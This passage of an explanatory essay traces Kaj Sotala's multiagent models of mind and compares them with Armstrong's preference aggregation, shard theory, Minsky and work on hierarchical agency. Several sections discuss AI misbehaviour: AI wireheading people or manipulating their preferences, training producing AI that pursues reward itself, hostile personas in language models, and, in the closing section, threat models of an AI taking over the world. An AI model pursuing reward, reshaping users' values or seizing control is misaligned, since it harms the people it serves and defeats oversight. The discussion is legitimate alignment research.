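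Sotala thinks this is basically correct. He identifies the player with the brain's general learning machinery, which searches for mental programs that bring reward, and the character with the emotional responses, tastes and identities that the search has found so far. Protectors are among the strategies that the machinery has learned, and the self-doubt that Richard lost in therapy was another. Sotala later said that the game analogy is wrong in one respect, because the player keeps changing the character during play. For example, people's priorities often change when they have their first child.

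The cryptographer Wei Dai had proposed something similar ten years earlier, in *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (2009). His imaginary agent has an unconscious master that cares about health, sex, status and power, and a conscious slave that controls what the agent does and says. The master governs the slave through pleasure and pain, and can also rewrite the slave's goals. It might make the slave obsessed with number theory because mathematicians have status, and the slave would then sincerely say that it loved mathematics for its own sake. The model also explains why people who like pleasure may still not want to be wireheaded. A wireheaded person has little chance of sex or status, so the master gives the slave an aversion to wireheading.

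Dai designed the agent as a test for anyone who hopes to extract a person's preferences. An AI could treat the agent as a whole, in which case the master's goals are the real ones and the slave's are just means to them. It could count only the slave's goals, perhaps because only the slave is conscious, but then the preferences it found would depend on when it looked. Or it could look for a compromise between the two. Dai didn't choose among these options. His agent is an easier case than Sotala's, because its master has a short list of fixed goals, while Sotala's player is a learning process that may not have any goals to extract.

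### Adding up a person's preferences

Sotala's 2020 post criticized a plan that Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had published in June 2019. The plan was to combine a person's preferences into a single utility function. Armstrong gave it at least a 10% chance of leading to safe AI, and a 95% chance of producing ideas that would help other approaches.

The plan starts with "partial preferences", in which a person compares situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. Armstrong looks for these in people's mental models rather than in their behavior. He and a colleague had already shown that behavior can't reveal an agent's preferences without further assumptions, even if one favors the simplest explanation. This result generalizes the problem of the essay-avoider. Since nobody has all their preferences in mind at once, the AI would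 also work out how the person would answer hypothetical questions brief enough not to change their mind.

Next, the AI would extend each partial preference to cover all possible worlds, give it a weight and add up the results. It would also consider meta-preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* summarizes the procedure as sorting preferences by level and combining them from the top down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman's wish to keep her bonus has a weight of 3 and her wish to give it away has a weight of 2. If she also wants to be more generous, that meta-preference might double the second weight to 4, and the AI would conclude that she should give the bonus away.

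Armstrong knows that people don't have utility functions. He wants to construct one anyway because he thinks it would stay stable if a mind became able to modify itself, while other kinds of preferences would tend to drift.

Sotala objects that all this takes place at the level of the character. The woman may want to be more generous only because her learning machinery has predicted that people will admire her for it. If so, the AI has doubled the weight of generosity because of a wish for admiration that it hasn't detected.

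The two men also disagree about a survey that Armstrong describes in *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*. In 1950, when Americans were first asked whether communist journalists should be free to report from the United States, 36% said yes, and 66% then agreed that American journalists should be free to report from the Soviet Union. When the question about American journalists came first, 90% said yes to it, and 73% then said yes to the question about communist journalists. Assuming the two groups were otherwise alike, the order of the questions determined the answer about communist journalists for at least 37% of people.

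Armstrong's explanation is that most of these people were mildly attached to both press freedom and their country, and the first question drew out one of these attachments. He thinks it's a mistake to ask which answer reflected their real values, because their values were underdetermined. This worries him because an AI meant to satisfy people's values could also push them toward whichever values are easiest to satisfy. And any method of making values precise involves choosing which ones to favor.

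Sotala agrees that values are underdetermined, but he doesn't think the survey shows it. He sees a political opinion as a strategy for getting something deeper. He thinks the order of the questions changed which information people considered when they picked a strategy, but not the deeper thing they wanted.

The percentages fit either explanation. Sotala doesn't say what the deeper values were, and until somebody does, his reading is hard to test. If people's answers helped them seem loyal, for example, the order of the questions should matter less when their answers are anonymous. If Armstrong is right, someone has to decide how to settle these people's values, but if Sotala is right, an AI could find out what purpose their opinions served.

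### Looking for the player's values

Sotala then tries to work out what the player does value. He first considers a therapeutic model in which people organize their lives around avoiding nine core feelings, including feeling alone, helpless, inadequate and worthless. Eby had found something similar among his clients, whose lasting self-esteem problems amounted to believing that they were bad, incapable or selfish. So perhaps the basic human values are to avoid such feelings.

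But the brain produces these feelings, so an AI with that goal could switch them off, which is wireheading again. The brain also learns when to produce them. It may make a person feel irresponsible to get them to pursue some goal that seems likely to bring relief. In that case the player is using the feeling as a tool, so avoiding it can't be the player's ultimate aim.

Avoidance also leaves out a lot, since happy people don't seem to do any less than unhappy ones. Sotala therefore turns to self-determination theory, an influential account of motivation. It holds that people need autonomy, competence and relatedness, which roughly mean a sense of control over their lives, skill at things that matter to them, and connection with others. This list is more appealing, but an AI could still produce the feeling of connection in someone who had no friends.

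Sotala ends up doubting that the player has values at all. The player is learning machinery with no concept of wireheading, human extinction, or perhaps even its owner's survival. Only the character can think about such things. Saying that the machinery values something may make no more sense than saying that a neuron values firing. Sotala's best guess is that human values exist at some hybrid level that includes parts of both the player and the character, if the two can be separated at all, but he says he is confused.

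His 2016 definition was already a hybrid of this kind. In it, rewards from the learning machinery attach feelings to concepts that the character can think about. The definition also included a check against wireheading, which works only if the person's learned values matter in their own right. Shard theory later offered an explanation of why a mind that learns from reward might still refuse wireheading.

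### Whose side to take

In the comments, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, suggested a shortcut, which is to let people choose which values they want an AI to act on. Byrnes identifies with the character, so he doesn't much care what the player wants.

Sotala answered with a deliberately silly example. A man feels generally unsafe, and his brain has come to associate cheesecake with safety. He doesn't know this. He believes the world should contain as much cheesecake as possible, and he has elaborate theories to prove it. An AI extracts this value correctly and fills the world with cheesecake. The man feels no safer, and his theories begin to seem hollow to him.

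This is a good reason not to take a person's stated goals at face value, but it's less of a problem for Armstrong than Sotala implies. Armstrong's plan already corrects for mistaken beliefs. If someone wants to date a particular person because they falsely believe it will make them happy and respected, the AI is supposed to count their wishes for happiness and respect, and steer them away from that person. Armstrong also allows for unconscious preferences, so if the AI could find the prediction that cheesecake brings safety, it would pursue safety. The example does show that the plan depends heavily on finding such predictions, and Armstrong had no working method for that.

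Another reader proposed satisfying both levels, by giving the player pleasure and the character whatever else it wants. Sotala thought a contented player might stop learning, to the point where a person who moved house would never form new habits. He also doubted that the player is after pleasure. Many meditators who can enter intensely pleasant states at will rarely do, and Sotala himself had found techniques that reliably made him happy but hadn't used them.

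Byrnes also proposed where each level sits in the brain. He put the character in the cortex, which learns a model of the world, and the player in the older structures beneath it, which signal that something good, bad or important is happening. For example, one of these structures matches a dark, scuttling blob to an innate template and raises an alarm, and the cortex learns that spiders are scary. The older structures can't detect whether someone is in debt or has just been promoted, so they depend on the cortex for this. If the cortex predicts fear, they produce fear, which seems to confirm the prediction. Byrnes thinks this is how self-destructive habits of thought can last for decades. His account also implies that only very simple values, such as less pain, can be built in, while an idea like fairness exists only in the learned model.

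A third reader objected that this puts the boundary in the wrong place. An unconscious coping strategy, such as the belief that cheesecake will make the bad feelings go away, belongs to the player, but it is learned, so it must be in the cortex. The reader preferred a comparison with machine learning, in which the character is a trained network, the player is the procedure that adjusts the network, and the older structures supply the reward. That is closer to Sotala's own description of the player as learning machinery. The reader added that coping strategies aren't hidden the way a player is hidden from a character, since people can ask themselves what they expect the cheesecake to do. Richard's therapist did more or less this with him. Being able to uncover coping strategies this way would be good news for value learning.

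### Preferences as a target since then

Armstrong later co-founded the company Aligned AI, where he worked on how an AI's goals should carry over to situations its training didn't cover. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, he describes an AI that learned from pictures of smiling people labeled "happy" and unsmiling people labeled "sad". The faces and the words always matched, so the AI couldn't tell from its training which of them mattered. When it sees pictures where they don't match, it should notice the mismatch and come up with several candidates for its goal.

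He still listed combining preferences and meta-preferences as one option, but he thought that experiments would have to show which methods worked. He also said that human preferences clearly aren't pieces of one well-defined utility function, and that there is no true essence of human value to find. His newer approach suits the cheesecake case better than his original plan. The man has always associated cheesecake with safety, so an AI that noticed he could now have one without the other could ask which he wanted before it maximized either.

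Recent work on alignment largely agrees with Sotala's case against preferences, usually without mentioning the brain. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences instead. Their sample probably exaggerates this, because they drew it from papers that cite four well-known works, three of which are explicitly about training AI on human preferences or feedback.

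*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) repeats two of Sotala's complaints from 2016, that a ranking of options mixes values with other influences, such as addiction, and that it contains no reasons. Economists have tried to fix this by leaving out choices made under addiction or correcting for biases, but they then need some other standard to decide which choices to leave out. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) summarizes an argument by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that people who rate an AI's answers are mostly judging whether an answer meets some standard, rather than saying what they want for themselves. And if preferences form partly through contact with AI, as *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues, a system can score well by changing what people want, which is the same worry Armstrong had about manipulation.

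There is less agreement about what to use instead. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, favors AI systems that are built for particular purposes and follow norms that the people affected have worked out together. This is close to Sotala's idea of ethics as negotiation, though Li's negotiation is only between people. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) rejects aggregated preferences in favor of a fixed minimum of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, on the grounds that people want these when they reflect on the AI they would like to have. This sides with the character on its best behavior. Sotala's question about the woman with the bonus applies here too, because people can aspire to honesty in order to be admired.

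## 2022 to 2026: comparison with shard theory and other multiagent accounts

Sotala's 2016 definition of values needed an extra check to stop an AI from wireheading people. In September 2022, Quintin Pope, a doctoral student in computer science, and Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, published an essay explaining why people might refuse wireheading of their own accord. Their account, shard theory, also breaks motivation into many learned pieces. Each piece, called a shard, is a set of influences on decisions that grew from similar past rewards and become active in certain contexts.

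Pope and Turner make three assumptions about the brain. The first is that most circuits in the cortex start out more or less random, so the genes supply learning rules rather than finished ideas. The second is that the brain constantly learns to predict its sensory input, which gradually gives it a model of the world. The third is that the brain does reinforcement learning, which means that when hard-wired reward circuits fire, it strengthens whatever thoughts and actions came just before.

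### The baby and the juice pouch

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby whose reward circuits respond to sugar. She waves her arms, happens to grab a juice pouch, and tastes juice. The reward strengthens the habit of grabbing a pouch when she sees one in front of her. Later, when she has a rough model of the room and knows there is juice behind her, she happens to turn around, sees the pouch, grabs it and drinks. Now the reward also strengthens turning around when she believes juice is behind her. After many such episodes, she has a family of juice-related habits, each tied to the situations in which it led to reward. Pope and Turner call this family the juice shard.

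When the baby starts to plan, her shards influence which plan she adopts. Pope and Turner call this bidding, meaning that a shard acts in ways that have made its favored plans more likely in the past. If remembering the taste of juice has tended to produce plans that end in juice, the juice shard will learn to bring up that memory at the right moment. Other shards bid too, so she may crawl toward the adult holding the pouch, which also satisfies her interest in adults.

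The argument about wireheading is that reward shaped her habits to seek juice rather than reward itself. Her world model contained juice when the rewards arrived but nothing about reward circuits, so the juice shard steers toward juice. If someone offers her an electrode years later that fires those circuits directly, she imagines the result and finds no juice in it, so the juice shard doesn't bid for the plan. If she also foresees that she would lose interest in juice, the shard bids against it.

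This works only while she can refuse. A single session with the electrode would strengthen whatever led to it, and she might soon have an electrode shard. That fits how many people avoid addictive drugs because they foresee the addiction. But the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller doubted that the theory explains much here, since he saw nothing in it to stop people from hacking their reward systems in all sorts of ways.

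### Where the two models differ

| | Sotala's model | Shard theory |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the parts | Learning, often from painful events, plus built-in alarms | Learning from reward, with few innate reactions |
| Trigger | Real or imagined situations that resemble earlier ones | Contexts that resemble those of earlier rewards |
| Bidding | For actions and for a place in consciousness | For plans |
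| Planning | One subagent plans, and others can overrule it | Shards influence a planner and mostly don't plan themselves |
| World models | Partly separate | Mostly shared |
| Trauma | Explains why protectors exist | No special role |
| Consciousness | The channel through which parts affect one another | No special role |
| What counts as a value | Concepts with feelings attached (2016), or good and bad clusters of experience (2019) | Things in the world model that shards steer toward |

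The last row matters most for value learning. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Berkeley research center where Turner was working, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend, and a friendship shard grows from them. On this account, the person values the friend, whereas in Sotala's 2019 account they value the experience of feeling loved. Most people would probably refuse a pill that made them feel loved by friends who had left them, which is easier to explain if they value the friends. Sotala's 2016 definition, in which people come to care about a concept for its own sake, explains this refusal as well as shard theory does.

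The two models also differ on what happens to a part that is never activated. Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, describes a "be healthy" shard that steers a person away from a candy store so that the candy shard never fires, just as one of Sotala's managers would. Chan says that the candy shard then gets no more reinforcement, while the health shard keeps getting stronger. In his toy version, each shard has a score, and its chance of being followed is proportional to e raised to that score. If both scores start at 0 and the health shard's rises to 3, the candy shard's chance of being followed falls from 50% to about 5%. In Sotala's model, avoidance has nearly the opposite effect, because a painful memory that never surfaces can't be revised and keeps its full strength. Both could be right, since avoiding candy means missing a reward, whereas avoiding a fear keeps a person from finding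 out that it's groundless.

### Two exchanges

In 2022, a reader asked Turner why he didn't consider shards to be full subagents. Turner guessed that even the most advanced shards wouldn't have private world models to consult in isolation from the rest. He mainly wanted to avoid suggesting that the brain is full of little people. A commenter, apparently Sotala, asked how this fit with therapies such as IFS, which seem to bring up parts with beliefs of their own. The commenter pointed out that upset people more easily recall bad things about their lives, so if different moods activate different shards, each shard will in practice draw on different memories.

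The commenter also cited the neuroscientists Michael Shadlen and Daphna Shohamy, who proposed that deciding takes time because memories have to take turns. Someone choosing between an apple and a chocolate bar retrieves memories that bear on each, such as how the chocolate tasted or a grandmother's apple pie. These memories are in physically separate networks, and only a few can reach the neurons that add up the evidence at any moment. On this view, the memory that licking juice tastes sweet is both a tiny model of the world and a shard, or at least an important component of one. A separate memory, containing nothing about juice, covers when adults expect a child to say "thank you".

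None of this settles the matter, because a single world model that retrieves different memories in different moods would look much the same. The two views differ on what happens when a person learns something new. If all shards share one model, a fact the person has fully accepted should reach every shard it concerns. Richard, the self-doubting therapy client, had presumably seen many confident people whom nobody hated, but his old belief didn't change until he held it in mind alongside a counterexample. His case favors separate models, although it comes from the therapists whose theory it illustrates.

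The second exchange began with Chan's December 2022 post "Shard Theory in Nine Theses". Chan contrasted shards with subagents, which he took to be more or less rational agents that each maximize a utility function. In his account, shards could be dormant most of the time, and by default they carried out learned strategies without planning. In January 2023, Sotala replied that most of his subagents were dormant most of the time too. His 2019 posts had also described bidding shaped by past success, and had distinguished goal-directed subagents from habitual ones, which mostly carry out reinforced strategies.

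Chan conceded the point and said that he should have read Sotala's posts. He said that he had taken his idea of subagents from more formal work in AI safety and would have placed Sotala closer to shard theory. But he found "habitual subagents" an odd phrase, because "agent" implies having goals. Sotala agreed, and said that he had drifted toward "subsystems" and "parts" for this reason. He might have renamed the series if he had thought of a better name, he said, although "subagents" at least pointed away from the picture of a single rational agent. The short description of *Multiagent Models of Mind* uses "subsystems" throughout. After this exchange, little remains of the supposed difference over planning, and the main disagreements concern world models, trauma and consciousness.

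### Criticisms of shard theory

Chan's concession supports a harsher complaint from a LessWrong reviewer, who wrote that almost nothing true in shard theory was original. The reviewer said most of it was already in work on multiagent minds or on predictive processing, the view that the brain mainly works by predicting its input, and that giving old ideas new names made it harder for alignment researchers to find that work and for outsiders to contribute. The reviewer credited the theory with getting people at AI companies to think about the structure of human values.

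LessWrong's *Subagents* index lists forum posts on the subject going back to 2008. One reader noticed that shards bid for plans much as regions of a lamprey's brain bid for control of its muscles. Sotala had already borrowed this kind of mechanism from research on the basal ganglia. *Shard theory is it true for humans* compares the theory with psychology and neuroscience, and finds that it resembles conditioning and leaves out top-down influences on what people learn. The theory's most useful contribution seems to be its argument that a learner rewarded for drinking juice comes to want juice instead of reward.

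Other readers objected that the theory explains less than it appears to. One asked whether it predicts any behavior that an ordinary neural network trained to estimate value wouldn't show, since such networks also learn responses that depend on context. Another complained that the theory has shards start as simple habits and end up as rational agents that negotiate, without explaining how they change. Chan noted that nobody had a precise definition of a shard or a procedure for finding one in a given agent.

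Miller and others objected to the first assumption. Twin studies and genetic data suggest that genes explain some of the differences in people's political attitudes and biases, which is surprising if the cortex starts out nearly blank. Turner answered that mathematical ability is heritable too, and nobody thinks the genome contains mathematics. Genes could affect how fast certain regions learn, or how their neurons are first wired together. Steven Byrnes's analysis of disgust shows another way genes could have an effect. He thinks the grimace is innate, while people learn which situations provoke it.

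These replies show that heritable values don't refute shard theory. But they would work equally well for almost any trait, so they don't make the theory any more likely. It would help if shard theorists could predict which values should be most heritable.

AI models that reason in text before they answer have given people a new way to judge shard theory. In *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents*, a forum discussion, one participant says that the theory describes current language models fairly well, since they don't single-mindedly maximize anything or treat reward as their goal. The participant also calls it a better theory of animals than of adult humans, and dangerously incomplete as a guide to future AI. A system that reflects on itself may resolve its conflicts and become a maximizer, or form an accurate concept of reward and start to pursue it.

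Chan had made a related argument in 2022. A baby can't tell juice from reward because they always arrive together, but when an AI is trained on thousands of different tasks, fewer and fewer things always accompany reward. Training would then favor systems that aim at reward itself. The discussion offers no experiments on this, and shard theory's supporters can partly answer it with their thesis that the more strategic shards gradually take control. But if one shard takes full control, the result is hard to distinguish from the single agent that the theory was meant to replace.

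### A society and a committee

Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, described the mind as a crowd of agents in *The Society of Mind* (1986). His agents are much simpler than Sotala's. When a child stacks blocks, an agent called Builder calls on Add, which calls on Find, Get and Put, and none of them has a concept of a tower. Builder may conflict with Wrecker, which knocks towers down. Both operate under Play, and the longer their conflict lasts, the weaker Play becomes against competing agents such as Eat and Sleep.

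Minsky's agents can also exploit one another. He describes getting sleepy while working on a problem, then imagining that a rival, Professor Challenger, was about to solve it. His anger kept him awake. In his terms, Work had used Anger to hold off Sleep. This is close to Sotala's advice to use a vivid image to recruit other subagents. The main difference is that Minsky wanted to explain how mindless pieces can produce intelligence, while Sotala wants to explain why intelligent people get stuck.

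John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, arrived at subagents from economics and decision theory. According to standard arguments, an agent without a consistent utility function can lose out through a series of trades that each look good to it at the time. In "Why Subagents?" (August 2019), he pointed out that these arguments depend on the agent being able to rank any two options. A committee whose members can each veto a change can't always rank two options.

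Suppose a woman has two subagents, ambition and comfort, and two possible jobs. A city job is worth 5 to ambition and 1 to comfort, and a village job is worth 1 to ambition and 5 to comfort. If she has the city job, ambition vetoes the move to the village, and if she has the village job, comfort vetoes the move to the city. She isn't indifferent between the jobs, because then a slightly better city job, worth 6 and 2, would draw her out of the village, and comfort still vetoes that move. No series of offers can harm her, because she accepts only changes that leave both subagents at least as well off. An observer who saw her turn down the village job might conclude that she prefers the city, but her choice depends on which job she started with.

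Wentworth and David Lorell partly reversed this argument in "Why Not Subagents?" (2023). They pointed out that vetoes waste opportunities. Suppose the woman is equally likely to get either of two offers. One would give ambition 4 points and take 1 from comfort, and the other would do the reverse. Because each subagent can veto a loss, she refuses both. If her subagents agree beforehand to let both through, each can expect to gain (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 points. A committee that can make such deals will behave more and more like a single agent with one utility function.

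Sotala's subagents would have trouble making deals because they can't see each other, and a frightened protector can outbid the rest just when it's supposed to honor one. On his account, therapy and some kinds of meditation make people more unified, which is what Wentworth and Lorell's argument predicts if those practices let the parts communicate.

### Agents made of agents

Jan Kulveit, who works on AI alignment and complex systems, argues in *Hierarchical Agency* (2024) that AI safety lacks good mathematics for agents composed of agents. He wants a theory that covers people, companies and their parts, and he requires the whole to be the same type of object as its members. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract doesn't meet this requirement, because a contract isn't an agent. One commenter replied that people have known about such models since Minsky, and that the parts of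 an AI system usually aren't much like agents.

Kulveit's earlier work draws on active inference, in which a mind predicts what it will sense and acts to make its predictions come true. In AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), he points out that a language model's answers already change the world, but the model learns little or nothing from the results. He asks what will happen as that feedback becomes faster. Richard Ngo, an independent researcher formerly at OpenAI, objects that nobody yet knows how to describe conflicting goals inside a single active inference agent. He thinks any goal that can learn will learn to avoid or win conflicts with other goals, which is how Sotala's managers behave. Ngo prefers to speak of coalitions because they usually divide into smaller coalitions of the same kind.

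*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) expresses this idea mathematically. It models an agent as a set of probabilities over outcomes, where the logarithm of an outcome's probability measures how good that outcome is for the agent. It combines agents by raising each agent's probability for an outcome to a power that reflects the agent's weight, multiplying the results together, and rescaling these products to add up to 1 across all outcomes.

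For example, suppose that two equally weighted subagents both assign a 70% probability to dinner with friends. One assigns 29.9% to writing and 0.1% to running, and the other reverses those two probabilities. The combined agent assigns about 95% to dinner and about 2.4% to each of the others. Each member's average score rises from about −0.62, when it acts alone, to −0.53, so both gain by joining. The paper includes a proof that both members can't gain when there are only two outcomes, since the combined probability then falls between the members' own. If the same holds for people, a conflict over whether to ask for a raise can't be settled to both sides' satisfaction until someone thinks of a third option.

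The paper also applies the theory to language models. Eliciting a benevolent persona brings out a hostile counterpart, and in the theory, drawing out and then suppressing that counterpart reduces misalignment more than reinforcing the benevolent persona alone. Sotala similarly claims that a part has to become active before it can change, but his method updates the part instead of suppressing it.

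### Would a divided AI be safer?

Sotala discussed AI directly in the last post of the series, "Quick thoughts on the implications of multi-agent views of mind on AI takeover" (December 2023). He responded to an argument that any sufficiently complex mind will have too much internal conflict to pursue one goal, so people should worry less about a single AI taking over the world.

He thinks the conflict is real but that people and organizations still act largely as if they had unified goals. He also suspects that much human inconsistency evolved for social reasons. If other people punish a trait, it is useful to suppress it in public but keep the desire to express it when nobody is looking. An AI trained for one goal might have no such incentive, but one trained like ChatGPT, to give widely acceptable answers to every question even when they contradict each other, might have nearly as much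 of it as humans do. A commenter added that a language model can imitate a far wider range of characters than any person can, and that training had not yet narrowed this range to human levels.

Sotala doubts an early takeover mainly because a mind has to decide how much priority to give each subsystem in each situation, and he thinks no formula can settle this in advance. Evolution has worked on the problem by trial and error for a very long time, yet many people still develop serious mental illnesses. Sotala imagines an AI that gives most of its priority to a subsystem for designing nanotechnology, and the subsystem then spends all its time on tiny theoretical details. The AI stays stuck if the other subsystems can't change the priorities, but if they can, each has a reason to seize control of them and keep itself in charge.

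He therefore thinks that the first superintelligent AI will probably be too divided to take over the world. This doesn't reassure him much, because AI can probably become far more unified than humans, and if enough developers build their own systems, one will eventually succeed. That last step assumes the early failures won't alarm developers enough to make them stop.
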